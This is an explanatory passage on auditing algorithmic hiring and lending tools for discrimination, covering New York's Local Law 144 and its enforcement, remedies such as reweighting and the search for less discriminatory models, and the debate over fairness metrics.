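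Public databases such as the AI Incident Database make these cases easier to find. They rely heavily on news coverage, so a rise in reports may mean more failures, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. Similarly, a lack of reports about discrimination based on caste or homelessness may mean only that nobody has looked for it.

### Matching the method to the harm

| Method | Groups it reaches best | Harms it can detect | What it cannot establish |
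|---|---|---|---|
| Matched applications | Groups that a name, date or club can signal | An employer's unequal treatment of comparable résumés | Bias in games, video interviews or credit scores |
| Language-model tests | Any group that text can signal, however small | A change in the model's answer when one detail changes | How a deployed system treats real applicants |
| Individual complaints | People who know about the tool and can get legal help | Fixed exclusion rules and refused adjustments | How many other people the tool affects |
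| Class and collective lawsuits | Large groups whose members appear in company records | Disparities in data that a court orders a company to disclose | Disparities by a trait that nobody recorded |
| Interviews | People whom researchers can find and who are willing to talk | Barriers that make people give up, and how they work | How common a barrier is |
| Participatory audits | Communities with organisations and time to take part | Harms that outside auditors would not think to test | Selection rates, unless the company shares its data |
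| Incident reports | Groups whose treatment attracts insiders or journalists | That a particular failure has occurred | Whether failures are becoming more common |

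## Turning a measured disparity into a remedy

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to measure disparities but not to correct them. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. *Null Compliance* explains that the law relies instead on applicants, who can avoid an employer after seeing a bad result, and on employers, who will ask vendors for fairer software if they fear bad publicity or an investigation. Neither can happen unless employers publish their audits.

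### Null compliance

For *Null Compliance*, students searched 391 employers' websites, with up to 30 minutes for each. Only 11 employers had posted both an audit report and the required notice to applicants. But the researchers could not conclude that the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them.

An employer with no audit on its website might not use automated screening, or might have decided that its tool is too minor a factor in hiring to require an audit. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have chosen not to publish an audit with bad results. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which the researchers call "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied, but not those that should have and didn't.

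Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using the tools the law covers for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. This satisfies the law but does not make the tools any fairer to applicants in other cities.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help the plaintiffs. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Another employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8, although the reason may be that it had stopped using the tool.

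Published results are therefore probably better than typical ones. Very few of the ratios the students found were below 0.8, but auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed believed that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule.

Credit law offers a partial model for changing this incentive. Under Regulation B, a lender that runs a voluntary self-test can keep the results out of a lawsuit, but only if it corrects any likely violation the test reveals. New York could offer employers similar protection for problems they find and fix, but rejected applicants would then lose evidence they might need to win compensation.

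Published audits seldom show whether the employer fixed anything. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers had posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. Few audits identified the version of the tool, so a better ratio could come from a better model or just a different set of applicants. The researchers recommend a city-run public archive in which every audit has a version number.

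### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had mostly waited for complaints, and few came. When the state auditors called the 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

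The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data, and how companies posted the results. These findings are not rulings, and one company may account for several of them.

All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review covered the employers that had done the most to comply and could not have found one that published nothing. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but neither a hotline that lost most test calls nor a review of these 32 companies was likely to produce any.

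The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask companies for demonstrations of their tools. It would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the problems the state auditors had identified. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and benefits when employers worry about fines.

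Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. His first cases concerned hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegal fees, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In a speech in the autumn, he set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws (The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*).

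The department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the city asks about them. Even so, as of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144.

Stricter enforcement would produce more and better audits, but it would not oblige an employer to change a tool with a low impact ratio. An employer or lender that wants to change such a tool can remove inputs, reweight the training data, set separate cut-offs for different groups or look for a better model.

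### Removing inputs

Removing race or sex from a model's inputs requires no group labels, but it achieves little because most models never had these inputs and other inputs carry much of the same information. To find these proxies, a developer needs group labels for at least a sample of people, and can then check how well each input predicts a person's group.

Removing a proxy carries little legal risk because everyone faces the same rule. But the model can become less accurate, since a proxy may also be a useful predictor. Groups with no labels may gain nothing. For example, an employer might drop commute distance after finding that it correlates with race, but keep employment gaps because nobody has checked how they affect carers.

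A Massachusetts settlement shows how removing a variable from a model works as a remedy, and when that remedy needs no statistics. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model for refinancing student loans had used the average loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college. Using that rate penalised applicants for how other people had repaid their loans, and it allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

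The attorney general also alleged that, until 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card. An audit by race would have grouped these applicants with citizens of the same race. But anyone who read Earnest's rules could have seen that none of them could be approved, and deleting one rule was enough to let them be considered. No court ruled on the allegations. In addition to one-off corrections, the settlement requires Earnest to keep testing its models for unfair disparities and to report to the state.

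### Reweighting the training data

Suppose an employer trains a model on the records of 100 past employees from each of two groups. Managers rated 60 people in group A as good and 30 in group B. Reweighting makes some records count for more in training, so that good ratings become equally common in both groups:

weight = (group's share of records × rating's share of records) ÷ share of records with both

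| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, good rating | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Group A, poor rating | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Group B, good rating | 30 | 1.50 | 45 |
| Group B, poor rating | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

The developer needs labels for past employees or borrowers but not for new applicants. Equal ratings in the training data do not guarantee equal selection rates, because the model may still rely on inputs that differ between the groups.

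The legal position is unsettled. The same model evaluates every applicant, but the developer used race to build it, and federal agencies that now oppose disparate-impact law may object to that use of race.

Reweighting does not help a group without labels. In Tomar's experiments with US census data, a model reweighted without any labels gave the same results as the ordinary one in all 560 test set-ups, because every weight was 1. Reweighting could even harm such a group. If the employer never recorded disability, a disabled member of group A with a good rating would count as only three-quarters of a record, so the model would learn less from that person's success.

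### Setting separate cut-offs

An employer or lender can keep the model and use a different cut-off for each group. This is the most direct remedy, because the organisation can choose cut-offs that produce whatever selection rates it wants. But the organisation must know every applicant's group when it decides, which makes this the most demanding remedy too, and there is no obvious cut-off for someone who declined to state their race.

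In the United States, it is generally illegal to correct a disparity by applying different standards to applicants based on race or sex. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to consider the same characteristics when assessing applicants.

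Those prohibitions are weaker for some groups that audits miss. The 1991 provision does not mention age or disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) does not let workers sue for being treated worse because they lack a disability, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal age discrimination law does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. Lenders may count age in favour of applicants aged 62 or over. Disabled people are therefore among the groups that employers could most safely favour with a lower cut-off, but employers seldom have labels showing which applicants are disabled.

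### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but give different results for particular people, so they can search for a less discriminatory alternative. They train a range of models with different inputs and settings, discard those much less accurate than the current one, and compare the remaining models' results by group. The figures below are invented.

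| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio, Black applicants | Impact ratio, Native American applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80.0% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Alternative 1 | 79.8% | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Alternative 2 | 79.7% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Alternative 3 | 76.0% | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A lender willing to accept a loss of up to one percentage point would reject alternative 3. If it looked only at Black applicants, it would choose alternative 1, which raises their ratio by 0.13 but lowers the ratio for Native Americans by 0.15. With labels for both groups, it could choose alternative 2, which is better than the current model for each.

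The search for a less discriminatory model requires race labels only for the people on whom the developer tests the models, and estimates of their race may be enough. The legal risk is lower than with separate cut-offs because all applicants face the same model and cut-off. Whether a less discriminatory alternative exists is also part of the analysis under Title VII. In its 2026 opinion, however, the Justice Department treats choosing a test for its racial results with suspicion, so an employer is safer if it can show that the new model predicts performance at least as well as the old one.

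The best-documented search for a fairer lending model ended in disagreement. The online lender Upstart considers where applicants studied. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, compared the loans Upstart offered to hypothetical applicants who differed only in their college. A graduate of historically Black Howard University would have paid nearly $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method but reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor its model.

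Upstart's monitor estimated applicants' race from surnames and addresses, found a gap in approvals for Black applicants and looked for alternative models. In its final report, in March 2024, the monitor wrote that it and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a smaller disparity. Upstart had accepted the monitor voluntarily, and the monitor could recommend a model but not impose one.

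The choice of tolerance can decide the outcome. In the example above, a lender that accepted no loss of accuracy would reject all three alternatives, even though a difference of 0.2 points might disappear when it retrained the models. The Upstart search also depended on surname and address, which don't reliably identify people who are Native American or multiracial. A search based on them could therefore have made the mistake in the table without anyone noticing.

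### Who pays when a measured gap closes

When the number of places is fixed, selecting more people from one group means selecting fewer from another. Suppose an employer interviews 70 people from racial group A and 30 from racial group B. To narrow the gap, it interviews ten more from B and drops the ten lowest-scoring people from A. If ten of the original 70 were disabled, and five of those were among the lowest ten, half of the disabled people originally chosen from A would lose their interviews, but an audit by race would show only the narrower gap.

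Tomar tested how often something similar happens to groups defined by race and sex together. Using data from the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey, Tomar compared an ordinary model with four methods of making it fairer on four prediction tasks, such as whether a person had a job or a high income. Whenever a method narrowed the gap between races or between sexes by at least one percentage point, Tomar checked the combinations of race and sex. The method failed if the gap between combinations grew by at least one point, or if accuracy for the worst-served combination fell by at least half a point.

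One method, which sets separate cut-offs to equalise error rates between groups, failed the check in 94.2% of its 15,147 apparent improvements. Tomar's other results do not support the apparent implication that the method helps women, or Black people, at the expense of a group such as Black women.

Much of the 94.2% is noise. Tomar also ran the ordinary model twice with complete labels, changing only random choices such as which records to sample. When the second version happened to have a smaller gap by race or sex, it failed the same check 55.0% of the time, although nobody had tried to make it fairer. Results for small combinations vary so much that an apparent improvement often comes with an apparent setback.

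Most of the failures also involved models too inaccurate for any auditor to recommend. Only 256 of the 15,147 cases came within one percentage point of the ordinary model's accuracy, the limit set in the audit. Among those, the failure rate was 61.7% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%), which Tomar could not distinguish from the rate for reruns alone. With so few cases, though, Tomar could have missed an excess of several percentage points.

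The method reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination, so the harm did not fall mainly on one combination. Those figures exaggerate the damage, because the method was designed to maximise a different measure, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome. On that measure, the losses were 5.7 points for the whole population and 3.2 for the worst-served combination. However, which combination was worst served changed in 73.4% of failures, compared with 58.4% in reruns, so variation between reruns does not explain all of the changes.

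Reweighting did better, as did a method that blends training records from different states and years. Fewer than 37% of each method's apparent improvements failed, a lower rate than for reruns. These results give little reason to fear that every correction by race or sex harms groups defined by both.

These results are less informative about the groups that audits usually miss. Tomar left out any combination of characteristics with fewer than 25 people in the test data and did not examine disability, religion or immigration status. An employer could run the same check on other characteristics only if it had labels for them.

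The experiment also bears on searches for less discriminatory alternatives, because Tomar's audit worked like such a search. It recommended the method with the smallest disparity, and one version considered only methods that were accurate enough. Running the audit again with complete labels changed the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons, while hiding labels during training changed it in only 37.3%. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But an employer that runs its search once may be choosing between models partly by luck, and a plaintiff's expert who repeats the search may get a different result.

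### Levelling down

Levelling down means making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Suppose a lender approves 90 of 100 reliable applicants in group A and 70 of 100 in group B. It can close the gap by approving 20 more from B or by rejecting 20 more from A. Either way, the two groups end up with the same rate of wrongful rejections, so both solutions would score perfectly on a fairness measure based only on the difference between the groups' rates.

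Tomar found a more extreme pattern, in which accuracy fell by a similar amount for every combination of race and sex. Equalising error rates tends to cause such losses because the rates of both wrongful rejections and loans that default must match across groups. If a model is less accurate for group B than for group A, lowering the cut-off for B reduces wrongful rejections but increases defaults. The lender can rarely make the predictions for B as good as those for A, so it makes the predictions for A worse.

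Levelling down can be justified. If a test gives one group an advantage that has nothing to do with the job, removing that advantage is fair even though the group's selection rate falls. But when a lender rejects reliable applicants only to make two percentages match, it denies them loans without giving anyone else one.

An auditor can detect levelling down by publishing each group's rates before and after the change, as well as the gap. In the lending example, the auditor would see whether B's approval rate for reliable applicants had risen to 90% or stayed at 70%. Tomar recommends reporting accuracy for the worst-served group next to accuracy for everyone, which requires no additional data. The better remedy for B is usually more information about its members, such as records of rent payments for people with thin credit files.

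### Adjustments for individuals

Statistical remedies work badly for disability because disabled people face different barriers from one another. Suppose an employer lowers the cut-off on a timed game for everyone who reports a disability. A blind applicant who cannot play the game still has no score, while an applicant with well-controlled diabetes gets help they may not need.

Under the ADA, an applicant with a disability can instead ask for a reasonable accommodation, such as extra time, a captioner or an interview in place of the game. The employer must provide one that works unless it would cause undue hardship. Nobody has to calculate a selection rate, so the right doesn't depend on how many applicants have the same disability.

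The applicant must, however, know what the test involves and be willing to disclose a disability before the employer has made an offer. Local Law 144 helps a little by requiring a notice that explains how to request an accommodation or a different process. DLA Piper describes this as a right to opt out, but *Null Compliance* notes that an employer need not offer an alternative unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. A blind applicant may therefore have a right to another assessment, while a migrant who finds the same game confusing does not.

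An accommodation also leaves the test unchanged, so the next blind applicant has to ask too, and one who gives up without asking gets no help. If several people request the same change, the employer should consider making it for everyone. Removing an unnecessary time limit would help disabled applicants who never disclose their disability, as well as older people and second-language speakers who are missing from every audit. When speed is part of the job, the employer has a good reason to keep the limit and accommodate people one at a time.

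### The dispute over what counts as addressing a disparity

A company that raises a group's impact ratio from 0.7 to 0.9 may say it has addressed the problem. Critics of fairness metrics doubt such claims even when the figure is accurate.

Anna Lauren Hoffmann's *Where Fairness Fails* (2019) argues that research on fair algorithms has inherited the limits of anti-discrimination law. Researchers look for a culprit, now a biased dataset or model instead of a prejudiced manager. They ask who is disadvantaged but seldom how others came to be advantaged, and they focus on how goods such as jobs and loans are distributed.

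In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described injustice that arises when many people and institutions follow ordinary rules and none of them intends harm. A lender, a school district and a zoning board can each act lawfully and together leave a neighbourhood with few creditworthy borrowers. Equalising the lender's approval rates would not change what the school district and zoning board do.

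Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the textbook with Barocas and colleagues, argued in a 2022 lecture that people mostly use quantitative tests of discrimination to justify the status quo. The default assumption in these tests is normally that there is no discrimination until the data proves otherwise. The tests examine one decision at one moment, often using data controlled by the company under suspicion.

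Defenders of measurement answer that courts and regulators need something they can act on. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that under civil rights law, the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A measured disparity gives a court a reason to ask an employer that question. The court can then order the employer to replace the test, but not to undo decades of segregated schooling.

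The critics' view implies that a group will remain far behind after a company achieves parity, and that companies will use good results to discourage further questions. The defenders' view implies that organisations will change what they do when a measured gap has consequences for them.

Good evidence supports both of the critics' predictions. Blattner and Nelson tried to make credit scores equally accurate by retraining the models and failed, which is evidence for the first. On the second, about discouraging questions, Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, displayed every result in green.

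The defenders can point to Earnest, where the state's case led to mandatory testing, and to the settlement with the car lender Ally. Broader evidence comes from federal contractors, which for decades had to set goals for hiring minorities. The economist Conrad Miller studied them in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), using the workforce counts that employers file with the EEOC. Five years after a workplace first came under these rules, the Black share of its employees had risen by 0.8 percentage points on average, and it kept growing even after the workplace stopped being a contractor. Miller attributes part of this to better methods of screening applicants.

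That programme combined measurement with hiring goals and the threat of losing contracts, so it does not show that measurement works on its own. New York's experience suggests that measurement alone often doesn't work, but it is a poor test of the defenders' view because the defenders assume that somebody will act on the numbers.

The positions conflict most where money and attention are limited, as on Native American reservations, where few people apply for a mortgage. A critic would reform land law before changing credit models. A defender can answer that the gap in applications is itself a measured disparity, and that nobody could have calculated it without lenders' records of applicants' race.
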